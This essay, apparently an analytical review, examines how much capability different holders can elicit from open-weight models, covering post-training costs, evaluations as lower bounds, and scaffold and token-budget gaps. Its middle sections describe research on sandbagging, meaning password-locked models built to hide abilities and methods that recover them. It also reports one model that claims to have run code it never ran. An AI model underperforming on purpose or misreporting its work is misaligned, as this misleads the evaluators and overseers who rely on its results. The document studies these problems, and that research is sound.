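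Prices are falling by a factor of 13 a year, according to Epoch AI's headline figure from September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites earlier estimates for a fixed level of ability, which range from factors of 9 to 900 a year depending on the test. At a factor of 13 a year, falling prices would offset a hundredfold increase in cost in under two years. But part of the fall comes from new, smaller models that match older ones, so a holder who keeps the same weights can't count on savings of that size.

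### Later estimates

The figure of "five to twenty times", which the British AI Security Institute's protocol cites, comes from the 2023 study and appears in many documents about AI policy. Epoch AI's summary of the study, published under the same title, gives "5 to 20x more compute at less than 1% the cost", though further down it gives the typical range as 5 to 30. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) repeats the claim in slightly different words, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) likewise concludes that even actors with few resources could use such methods. None of these documents independently confirms the claim. Nearly all the methods date from 2022 and 2023, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out.

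New estimates are rare. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), which collects the evidence on progress in AI software, lists only three for post-training. One is the 2023 study, and another is an informal figure from Anthropic of a threefold improvement per year, given without reasoning. METR has studied the effect of post-training experimentally, but has not expressed it as a multiple of training compute.

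The remaining estimate is Epoch AI's own, from 2025. *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compared OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, o1, with GPT-4o, which was probably its starting point. It used a curve fitted to the scores of OpenAI's models to estimate how much more compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On a test of PhD-level science questions, it would have needed about 9 times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, including two of Anthropic's, the gain was equivalent to 1 to 100 times as much compute, with a central estimate of 10 times. For the Anthropic pair, about half of the gain seemed to come from the extra training and half from letting the model think for longer, which multiplied its output by 10 to 20.

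This is weak evidence on its own, since Epoch AI had few data points and had to guess which models shared a base. It does suggest that gains of around tenfold are possible on newer models, and across more subjects than most of the 2023 methods covered, since only about a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. But the developers achieved these gains, not outsiders with a copy of the weights. Epoch AI thinks the reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the training compute, but even a tenth of the cost of a run worth hundreds of millions of dollars is far more than a small holder can afford.

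A method may not have a single compute-equivalent gain. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the gain as a function of the amount of compute, because some training improvements help large models much more than small ones. Davidson and colleagues had noticed the same thing with chain of thought, so a gain measured on a 2022 model may be too low or too high for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Eli and Joel tried to work out a trend from the 2023 study for the risk-assessment group SaferAI. They decided that the data were insufficient and that somebody needed to run experiments, especially on how methods combine.

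*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that better elicitation is unlikely to lift a model to the level of one trained with orders of magnitude more compute. This supports the second view's claim that weights are the scarce part, because better elicitation of an old model would not make up for lacking a new one. The argument does not cover how two holders of the same new model would compare.

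### Models that come already post-trained

Post-training has become much more expensive at the frontier since 2023. SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, and that for 18 months its gains came from post-training and from using more compute for reinforcement learning. The cost figure of under 1% doesn't apply to work on that scale, and a small holder couldn't copy that work even from a complete description.

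Proponents of the second view have a good reply, which is that the holder doesn't have to do this work. Developers usually release open models after post-training, so the file already contains the results. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, came only a few months after K3. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports particularly large improvements on tasks that involve repeated coding, tool use, debugging and revision. A holder of K3 might have spent the autumn trying to bring out those same abilities. In November anyone could download a model that had them, and a company that had done its own coding work on K3 may have found much of it obsolete.

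A holder without the machines to run such a model can rent them. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Releasing the weights allows other companies to host and modify the model.

A downloaded model comes with only the elicitation that its developer chose to do. This includes tool use and programming, which many customers want, but not a particular hospital's way of writing case notes. A well-resourced holder downloads the same improved model and can build on it. Post-trained releases therefore give a small holder more capability for little effort, but they do not necessarily close the gap with well-resourced holders. They also continue only as long as developers choose to publish their best versions.

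### The industry's case for open weights

Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated July 24, 2026, gives an optimistic account of what holders can do with open models. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) lists 235 company signatures as of August 2. Google and OpenAI signed within days, although they sell mostly closed models. Anthropic had not signed when Axios published *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* on July 27.

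According to the letter, startups, universities and public institutions can build on advanced models without training one from scratch. They can keep control of their data, "evaluate and adapt models to their own needs", and own the specialised capabilities that result. The letter gives no figures for what this costs or how many organisations do this. Many signatories would profit from wider adaptation, since they sell chips, cloud computing or tools for fine-tuning.

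The signatories also want the government to expand access to computing power for startups and researchers, and to invest in shared datasets, tools and evaluation frameworks. These are much the same complementary assets that are scarce according to the first view. If everyone who had the weights could adapt a model cheaply, the signatories would have less reason to ask for public money to supply these assets.

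## The view that no holder knows the ceiling

The third view is that nobody can tell how close the best results anyone has got from a model are to everything it can do. People who think elicitation favours rich holders and people who think it spreads cheaply don't have to settle this, because they disagree about how soon a small holder can match those results. A test score shows the least a model can do, and no amount of spending can make it show the most. So even a large company with a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro is guessing at what the model can do, and a stranger may find something in the same weights that the company missed.

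### What a failed test shows

If a model repairs a program correctly without looking up a published solution, it can repair that program under those conditions, even if it fails on the next attempt. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats such a success as conclusive, though it is less clear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompt, tools and budget it was given. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it "a commonplace" that tests bound capability only from below.

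Even within one setup, a run of failures leaves a good deal of room. Suppose a model fails a task in all of 20 independent runs. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^20. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

The model might therefore succeed about one time in seven. For larger numbers of runs, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, so about 300 straight failures bring it down to 1%, and about 3,000 bring it down to 0.1%.

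All these limits apply only to the prompt, toolset and budget tested. For example, more runs of Lewis's plain setup in the small context window would not have indicated that Qwen3.6 could solve more than twice as many tasks in the large one.

Rare successes matter most to holders who use a model heavily. Jones, Tong and colleagues point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) that test sets contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A model that succeeds at a task once in 1,000 attempts has a 74% chance of failing 300 test runs in a row. A holder that runs the task a million times will get about 1,000 successes, and can pick them out if a program can check the answers.

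Jones and colleagues also offer a partial solution. They estimate how likely each test query is to produce the behaviour, take the ten highest probabilities, and extrapolate from them to a much larger number of queries. In one group of tests on models from 2024, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. But the method assumes that later queries resemble the test queries, so it can't account for a user with an unusual idea or a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

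What a holder can learn about its model also depends on the person who grades the answers. Mahran models a tester as someone who can tell only some things apart, and proves that a test cannot certify finer distinctions than the tester can draw. A holder who can't tell a competent Greek translation from an excellent one will not learn that its model produces excellent ones, however much it improves the prompt. To find that out, it needs a better judge, or several judges who notice different things. Mahran's strongest conclusion, that behaviour alone can never show that an ability is missing, applies to models that do not cooperate with the test.

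Developers sometimes refer to upper bounds on capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* states that the company assesses capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Reasoning effort is only one control, and setting it to maximum doesn't account for what a better scaffold or further training could add. This gap matters less for a model that stays on OpenAI's servers than it would for one with published weights.

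### The missing upper bound

In *The Evals Gap* (2024), Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, named the wider problem and warned that rigorous safety claims could require more and better tests than anyone has. A good suite of tests can take a small team months, and each more capable model has more uses to cover. Elicitation added to the difficulty because evaluators had no principled way to quantify "how hard we tried" and no way to establish an upper limit on a model's capabilities. They were also few, with limited time to predict what a vast number of users would later find.

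Apollo concedes in a footnote that a failed test is some evidence that the ability is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely the test is to bring out the ability if it exists, which nobody can measure. Suppose a holder thinks there is a 50% chance that its model has some ability. If the test would bring out an existing ability 80% of the time, one failure lowers the holder's estimate to 17%. If the test would do so 20% of the time, the estimate falls only to 44%.

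Apollo thinks more people, money and time can close the gap, though it has an interest in saying so because it works in this field. The remedy also fits well with the view that elicitation favours rich holders, because if effort reduces the uncertainty, the holders with the most staff know the most about their models, even if they don't know everything.

Clymer, who wrote Redwood Research's post on when elicitation bounds risk, asks when a developer's own results can serve as an upper limit on what the people it is worried about could get from a model. The developer assembles a team to stand in for those people. If the team has more labour and skill than they do, its best result is probably at least as good as theirs. A hundred full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for a scattering of lone criminals, and the contractors can read the same published research.

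Anyone in the machine-learning research community might work on an open-weight model, and Clymer doubts that a developer can substitute for that whole community. The community's methods also improve after the test. A developer can repeat its tests as methods advance, but if the results are alarming, it can restrict the model only if it has kept the weights on its own servers. A rich holder therefore has only partial knowledge of the ceiling. It may have a good idea of what one weaker rival could do with the model this month, but a poor idea of what somebody somewhere will do with it next year.

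Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) apply this to regulation in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*. They argue that a developer's evaluation measures what the developer could bring out with its own prompts, scaffold and fine-tuning budget, and that someone with a better scaffold, more computing power or different intuitions can exceed that result. In their experiment, they had a very small model, with 1.2 billion parameters, look for nine flaws they had planted in a short program. Inside a full pipeline of other tools, the model found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop. Without the pipeline's handmade parts, it triggered none of the flaws and pointed to two of the faulty lines.

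The experiment is weaker evidence of a hidden ceiling than it looks. Conventional software did nearly all the work, and the researchers had adjusted the pipeline to these nine flaws over five versions. Another part of the pipeline had already found the one flaw they credited to the model. The experiment does show that testing a bare model is a poor way to predict what people can do with a system built around it.

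Riegler and colleagues want regulators to assess whole systems, because restricting access to single models is not enough. They concede that the elicitation gap is the best case for restricting access, since holding a model back is "a rational hedge" if its developer cannot work out what others will elicit. They respond that restriction is necessary but insufficient, and that developers should publish test results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions. They want developers of open-weight models to do their elicitation before release, while they still have control, and independent parties to have the resources to run tests that developers can't.

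Another argument for restricting models is that most attackers lack the expertise to build a good scaffold and so depend on a strong model. Those who think no holder knows the ceiling accept this for the typical attacker, but reply that well-organised groups have the expertise and that anyone can use a scaffold once somebody publishes it. Restriction also disadvantages small holders, who cannot elicit anything from weights they never receive, while the developer keeps whatever it discovers later.

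### Many people searching

If nobody knows the ceiling, the number of people looking for it matters as well as their resources. Suppose a developer's team has a 60% chance of finding some useful ability in a model, while each of 1,000 small holders has a chance of 0.5%. If the small holders search independently, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 99%

In practice, small holders download the same scaffolds and read the same guides, so a thousand of them may amount to far fewer separate searches. Each one also has only a 0.5% chance of success. If the one that succeeds publishes what it found, the others benefit, but the developer can read about it too. So small holders may well beat the rich holder as a group, without any one of them being ahead of it.

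Outsiders have sometimes elicited better performance from a model than its developer did. The forum post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* gives examples involving older models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, a 2024 model, but METR had already got 0.51 from it. The model's successor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test, so the gap between testers was ten times the gap between models. On one set of cybersecurity tests, Meta had reported a score of 5%, which other researchers raised to 100%.

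The post describes its examples as cherry-picked, and METR is a specialist organisation, not a typical small holder. In these cases, owning the model and having plenty of money did not guarantee the best elicitation. But the developers may simply not have tried very hard, and a developer can increase its effort more easily than a charity can.

### Experiments with a known hidden ability

Nobody can check how much an elicitation method has missed in an ordinary model, but they can in a password-locked model, because the password reveals its full ability. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) reports experiments on open models with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers locked the models' ability to write code, solve mathematics problems, criticise code and answer exam questions, then tried to recover the hidden performance without the password.

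On tasks that call for a long answer, fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the locked ability. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives a model so little to learn from. Training on one subject often unlocked others, even when the team had locked them with different passwords. When the example solutions came from a weaker model and were often wrong, the locked model's performance stayed below its true level no matter how many the team used.

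The team also tried reinforcement learning, which needs grades but no solutions. This recovered most of the performance on code, but it worked badly in mathematics when the locked model was imitating a very weak one, because there were hardly any correct attempts to reward.

In 2025, *The Elicitation Game* tested more methods and a tougher lock based on circuit-breaking, which diverts a model's internal signals each time the model runs. On multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, prompting brought out the hidden ability under both kinds of lock, and combining several prompting methods helped. Activation steering, which adjusts the internal signals directly, failed. On programming tasks under the tougher lock, prompting also failed, and only further training worked.

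The results held up on a larger model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, used locked versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Prompting was unreliable, but fine-tuning on one correct demonstration restored full performance on the task every time. Fine-tuning also raised the scores of some models that had no lock, in one case by 10 percentage points on a test of advanced science questions.

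Even so, the testers missed one of the locked abilities. They used up their 80 working hours for this stage before they could train the model on tasks that involve tools. When the researchers did this training afterwards, the model's score on a set of security puzzles rose by about 35 points, compared with 13 when they used the password. Either the training taught the model something new, or the researchers had underestimated the ability they had locked.

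### Why fine-tuning recovered most

Fine-tuning probably worked so well because it had little to change. A locked model can already answer well or badly, and some mechanism selects which it does. A prompt has to trigger the strong answers through that mechanism as it is, while training can change the mechanism itself, and one good example may be enough to do so.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, looked for this selection inside the models. They recorded the internal signals of a locked model with and without the password and worked out the direction in which the two sets of signals differed. They then replaced each signal *h* at a few chosen layers with

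*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v* + *t v*

where *v* is the direction and *t* is the value along it in the unlocked state. In one small Qwen model, that value was about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. Small shifts did nothing. Accuracy stayed low until the value had moved somewhat more than halfway, and then it jumped. This would explain why the gentler form of steering had failed a year earlier.

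Setting the value all the way to its unlocked level recovered 94 to 101% of the lost performance on multiple-choice questions in eleven models, about as much as fine-tuning, without changing any weights. On locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, Le and colleagues found that the method recovered 99% and 94% of the gap in two versions of Mistral 7B, and 44% in Gemma 2. A method that had looked like a failure in 2025 worked on the same weights in 2026, which is good evidence for the view that a reported ceiling reflects the methods people have tried.

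The method failed on models locked by circuit-breaking. It also depends on recordings of the model in its unlocked state. For the password-locked models, those recordings came from runs with the password, and a holder who has never seen the ability has nothing comparable to record.

Changing a model's weights or internal signals requires a copy of the weights, or a provider that offers to do it. Someone who uses a model through an interface can write prompts and build scaffolds, and can sometimes pay for fine-tuning on the provider's terms. The holder of an open-weight model can use all the methods that worked in these experiments. In this respect, a small holder may be able to learn more about an open model than a large customer can about a closed one. Training data is a small obstacle, since one worked example can be enough. Hardware is a bigger one, since none of these locked models had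 more than 70 billion parameters and Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion.

### Fine-tuning as a detector

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use training to find out whether a behaviour is already there. Their idea is that a model needs less change to adopt a behaviour it already has. They fine-tune it on a few hundred examples of the behaviour but update only a random share of the parameters, usually between 3 and 25%. For larger models, this is a share of a small add-on that they train in place of the model's own weights. They then calculate

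*R* = score after training a share of the parameters ÷ score after training all of them

and compare the result with other models or other behaviours. If the behaviour was already present, a small share should achieve most of the effect, so *R* should be close to 1. With too large a share, any model learns the behaviour and the difference disappears.

Kane and colleagues built five models with a planted bad habit, such as leaving out warnings about obvious risks, and five matching models without one. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the two groups, but limited fine-tuning separated all five pairs. They also tested this fine-tuning on a habit that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an ordinary open-weight model, occasionally claims to have run code it has not run. This behavior did not appear with their test prompts, and other researchers had needed a large automated search to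 find prompts that triggered it. With 5% of the add-on's parameters trained, *R* was 0.64 for this habit and 0.00 for two others that the search had failed to find.

The experiments took about 541 GPU-hours, and single runs on the smaller models took between 14 and 89 minutes on one GPU. A small holder could afford that. But the method detects a model's tendencies, and Kane and colleagues did not test it on abilities. It needs examples of the behaviour, so the holder has to guess what to look for, and it doesn't show when the behaviour will appear. Nobody has yet measured how often it misses a behaviour or raises a false alarm.

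### Planted and undiscovered abilities

In the experiments with locked models, researchers hid the abilities deliberately. An ability that people have merely failed to notice may be harder to bring out, as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* acknowledges. The locked models had trained specifically on the strong behaviour, which may have made it easier to bring out than an undiscovered ability. Even their weak answers were attempts at the right kind of solution, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on. The reasons an ordinary model underperforms may also be more complex than a simple password rule. Taylor and colleagues give a similar warning about their own success with single demonstrations.

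Some results reduce this worry. The 2024 team trained a few very small models in the locked state from the beginning. Unlocking these models took two to four times as much data, but still not much. Le and colleagues recovered 95 to 101% of the performance gap in models that had learned to underperform through reinforcement learning, without any password. But the direction they had to adjust differed between kinds of lock, so what they learned from planted locks may not help with an ability hidden for some other reason.

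An undiscovered ability could also be easier to elicit, since nobody has trained the model to withhold it, but it is hard to know that there is something to look for. Full recovery in these experiments means that a method brought out everything the researchers had hidden. As Clymer notes, such a test can only check a method against performance that somebody has already observed. The researchers also locked only abilities that a prompt could reach. No password unlocks an ability that appears only with the right tools and two million tokens of work, and a holder can learn little about such an ability from these experiments.

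The method that worked best also needs someone who can show the model a good answer. Where a model could outdo every available expert, nobody can write that answer, so the holder has to grade the model's own attempts instead. Imitating people may also hold a model back. Clymer mentions that AI agents on RE-Bench checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did, a habit that training on human demonstrations would have removed.

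## How large the gap is on current models

If elicitation favours well-resourced holders, skilled work on a current model should get much better results than a free setup does, but only slightly better results if the methods have spread. Measured gaps range from zero to 95 percentage points, and much of that variation comes from differences in the default setups the researchers started with.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

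In March 2024, METR tried to separate what a developer's post-training adds to a model from what outsiders can add afterwards. It used 195 tasks, such as repairing a server, building a small web service and answering hard science questions using a browser, none of which had been used to develop the agents. Each run could use up to 500,000 tokens, by which point extra tokens no longer helped.

GPT-4's base model solved 5% of the tasks in a simple scaffold that offered only a command line and Python. In the same scaffold, the version that OpenAI had post-trained and updated in June 2023 solved 30%. METR then changed that version's prompts, added tools for browsing, file editing and structured reasoning, and trained a second model on 8,947 human ratings of possible actions. The finished agent, which generated eight actions at every step and took the one with the highest predicted rating, solved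 38%. The 8-point gain from METR's work was not statistically significant.

Two public scaffolds, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct (a loop in which the model reasons, acts and reads the result), did noticeably worse than the simple one. So someone who used a popular scaffold in 2023 could have got less out of GPT-4 than someone who wrote a short program.

Post-training made about as much difference as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the best scaffold. People who download an open model usually get that kind of gain for free, which leaves holders competing over a gain closer to the 8 points. If the numbers held in general, they would favour the view that elicitation spreads, but METR gave several reasons to be careful with them.

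The measured gaps may be too large because the tasks' difficulty suited these agents. METR kept some groups of tasks only if an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo had some success on them, which tends to spread the scores out. METR also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, which could probably have scored above 5% with better prompts.

On the other hand, OpenAI had probably already trained GPT-4 for work of this kind. There might be more easy gains left in dangerous abilities that OpenAI had not tried to improve. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's interface, whereas someone with the weights could use stronger methods. METR also skipped obvious steps, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It had tuned its scaffolds mainly for GPT-4. With equal tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo might have come closer to GPT-4, which would make the gains from elicitation look larger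 relative to the difference between the two models. METR expected substantial room for improvement to remain.

### Published scores that were far too low

Other results on models from that period look very different. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) collects two cases from computer security. One is CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests from 2024. Meta reported a 5% success rate on its tests of buffer overflows, a common type of memory error, and an outside team, Google's Project Zero, later raised that to 100%. On a harder group of memory errors, Project Zero raised the success rate from 24% to 76%. The team did this with fairly straightforward changes to the agent.

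The other case is InterCode-CTF, a collection of hacking puzzles. Earlier work had reported success rates of up to 40%. Petrov, Volkov and two colleagues reached 92% with GPT-4o after five weeks of elicitation.

In the best-known programming example, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) got a score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. Their plain scaffold had a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped after 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The best public scaffold known to use the same model reached 62.2%. Top-ranked scaffolds usually use more computing power on each task, and many also build in knowledge of the test, for example through separate prompts for isolating the bug, writing test cases and trying again.

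This comparison uses the best of many teams' attempts, while METR's 38% came from one team, so selection explains part of the difference between 29 points and 8. The best public scaffold is still a fair comparison for a small holder that can download it and pay to run it.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast a smaller gap on the security test Cybench. They predicted scores for January 2026 of 55% with little elicitation and 66% with a lot, compared with 54% and 87% on SWE-bench Verified. They thought this was probably because far fewer people had worked on Cybench. If so, a small gap on a test may only mean that few people have tried to raise scores on it.

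An agent can also do poorly because it hasn't been connected to the machines a task requires. In March 2025, Petrov and Volkov ran a contest with 20 puzzles, chosen so that their own agent would solve about half. Four of the seven AI entries solved 19, including an off-the-shelf Claude Code scaffold with a prompt for such puzzles. A week later, the same setup solved 5 of 62 puzzles in a larger contest, where the best AI entry solved 20. About two thirds of the puzzles in the larger contest required working with external machines, which nobody had set the agent up to do.

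All these models are now old, and the tests are largely too easy for newer ones. The results are good evidence that experts can miss most of what a model can do, but poor evidence of how often this still happens.

### Methods that stopped helping

During 2025, some researchers found that familiar elicitation methods could add nothing or even do harm. In *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore*, Khan (2025) tested a prompt full of rules on school mathematics problems, including rules to use only the numbers given and to avoid outside common sense. GPT-4o solved 97 of 100 problems with these rules and 93 when asked simply to think step by step. GPT-5 did worse with the rules, solving 94.0% of 1,317 problems compared with 96.4% with the simple request. Khan argues that the rules kept the weaker model from making wrong assumptions but led the stronger one to read the questions too literally.

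This evidence is weak because Khan ran each prompt only once per problem, and the lead on GPT-4o was four problems. It is also unclear which model Khan tested as GPT-5, since its version label is dated October 2024, ten months before OpenAI released GPT-5.

*AI-Based Measurement of Innovation* (2025) tested three versions of a step-by-step prompt on GPT-4.1. Two lowered the score in the first study, but all three raised it slightly in the second.

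Fine-tuning also made a large difference in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), which tested whether models could predict which ideas in AI research would work. GPT-4.1 started near chance, at 51.9%, and reached 77% after training on the outcomes of past ideas. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less from the same data, going from 45.0% to 53.7%. Training GPT-4.1 on its own reasoning added nothing, probably because a model that is close to guessing writes little sound reasoning to learn from. Some of GPT-4.1's 25-point gain may be new learning rather than elicitation.

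The difference may arise because developers had already trained their models heavily on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, but not on judging research ideas. An outsider's prompt would then add little on mathematics and reasoning tasks, and might interfere with methods that already work.

### Opus 4.5 in two tests

CORE-Bench Hard tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers. In late 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents, ran Claude Opus 4.5 on it. The model scored 42% with CORE-Agent, a scaffold for this test, and 33% with a general scaffold, according to the leaderboard's page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*. Nicholas Carlini, who was not on the team, then told them that the model did far better with an updated scaffold built on Claude Code. In its post *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*,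 the team says it spent three days checking his results and agreed.

The leaderboard's page on *Claude Code* now lists Opus 4.5 at 78%, at a cost of $87 compared with $169 in CORE-Agent. The older Opus 4.1 scored 42% in Claude Code, so CORE-Agent had made the newer model look no better than its predecessor. *CORE-Bench Hard* notes that Claude Code's advantage was even larger after the team corrected some grading errors by hand, and the team declared the test solved. Claude Code was already available, yet specialists in comparing agents published the lower score first.

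Two months later, METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found no gain for the same model in the same scaffold. It compared Claude Code and Codex with METR's much simpler default scaffolds on time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR resampled its results many times to see how far chance could explain a difference. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in the default scaffold in 50.7% of the samples, almost exactly a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold, in only 14.5%.

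METR's versions of the two products were a little rough. People mostly use such scaffolds interactively, but the agents in the test worked without a user, and GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering further help. Raising the token budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million barely changed the result.

The most likely explanation for the two results is that the default scaffolds differed. METR's simple scaffolds already worked well enough for the models, while CORE-Agent evidently hindered Opus 4.5. A gap of 36 points on one test therefore doesn't mean that Claude Code generally adds 36 points.

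### Assistant tasks, optimisation and games

Several studies from the summer of 2026 found large gaps on frontier models. Starace measured a 28-point gap for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions of GAIA, a test of general assistant work such as browsing and reading files. Opus scored 56% in a ReAct loop and 84% in a scaffold that divides the work among a planner, an actor and a reviewer. GPT-5.5 varied by only about 6 points across the three scaffolds tested.

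Starace had predicted that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold. This held within the Claude family on the easier questions, but on the harder ones Opus had the largest gap of all five models. However, the ReAct scaffold had different tools, so the 28-point gap doesn't measure the effect of the loop's structure alone. It also leaves out runs affected by a software fault, and counting those as failures reduces it to 14 points. Starace also ran all models with their reasoning mode off, and a model that plans before it acts may have less need for a separate planner.

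Another experiment, in June, used a task without a natural end. An agent had to write instructions for a poem-writing model so that its poems would score well with a hidden judge. The agent could learn the judge's preferences only by submitting poems for scoring, and it had a fixed number of scores to use. When it was allowed many scores, Claude Opus 4.6 tended to stop early and leave many of them unused.

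Two changes together roughly doubled the results at every budget. First, the researchers told the agent that near-perfect scores were possible and gave it general advice on searching. Second, when the agent submitted a final answer, the scaffold ended that run and started a fresh agent with the saved instructions, a summary from the previous agent and all the files. For GPT-5.5, adding only the statement that high scores were possible raised the result from 0.133 to 0.412.

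Other attempts failed. When the scaffold prompted agents to keep working after each submission, 13 of 15 runs ended with the agent insisting it had no useful ideas left, and on average more than half the budget was unused. When the scaffold prevented agents from finishing until they had used 95% of the scores, they wasted them on very large batches. A long prompt urging agents to try hard did not help, nor did a more elaborate scaffold in which a manager divided the budget among other agents.

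A holder could copy the handoffs in an afternoon, though they used more tokens. The prompt is harder to reuse on a new problem because it included a true and useful fact that people rarely know in advance, which is that a near-perfect solution exists. The experiment covered only one kind of task, with five judges.

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to explore abstract, turn-based environments and work out the goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it. In July, OpenAI found that the score tripled when the scaffold kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

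OpenAI has an interest in showing that its model is better than its leaderboard score indicated. But ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both a standard scaffold, which carries forward notes that the model selects, and one that preserves the model's reasoning. Preserving reasoning is one of the easiest forms of elicitation, provided that someone notices the reasoning is being lost.

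### Larger token budgets

The UK AI Security Institute measured how much frontier models gain from working for longer. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 far more tokens than usual. A simple scaffold condensed long histories and let the models submit repeatedly. The table shows their gains beyond the upper end of the usual token budget.

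| Test | Usual budget, tokens | Extended budget, tokens | Increase | Average gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.4× | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 16 million | 30 million | 1.9× | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 10× | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 78× | 11.9 |
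| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 625× | 0.3 |

The gains in programming are small partly because the budgets were already generous. That can't explain the HealthBench result, where using more than 600 times as many tokens made almost no difference. The two large averages are uncertain by about 10 points either way, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems.

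The scoring was also lenient, since one correct submission was enough. In half the runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. Even the smaller gain depends on someone being able to pick out the right answer afterwards.

McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually make better use of a large budget. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens. If this continues, a holder who keeps to the same small budget will see a smaller share of what each new model can do.

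### Scaffolds for programming in late 2026

The best recent data are on programming, where the gaps between free scaffolds are mostly small. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Each model's success rate differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

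In October, *SWE-Bench Pro V2* tested three open-weight models on 642 repair tasks using different scaffolds. The mini-SWE-agent scaffold gives a model only a command line, while Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing. The table shows the share of tasks solved and, in brackets, the number solved out of the 51 hardest.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
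| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% (43) | 96.6% (44) | 96.4% (44) |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% (45) | 96.0% (41) | 97.7% (45) |
| Inkling | 89.9% (29) | 84.1% (21) | 91.6% (32) |

With Kimi K3, a small holder who can afford to run the model loses almost nothing by using the most basic scaffold. With Inkling, the weakest of the three, picking Pi lowers the score by 6 to 7 points. Across all runs, the choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Most of the rest was due to the task and to chance. Scores this close to 100% leave little room for a gap, but the scores of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 also varied little between scaffolds on the hardest tasks.

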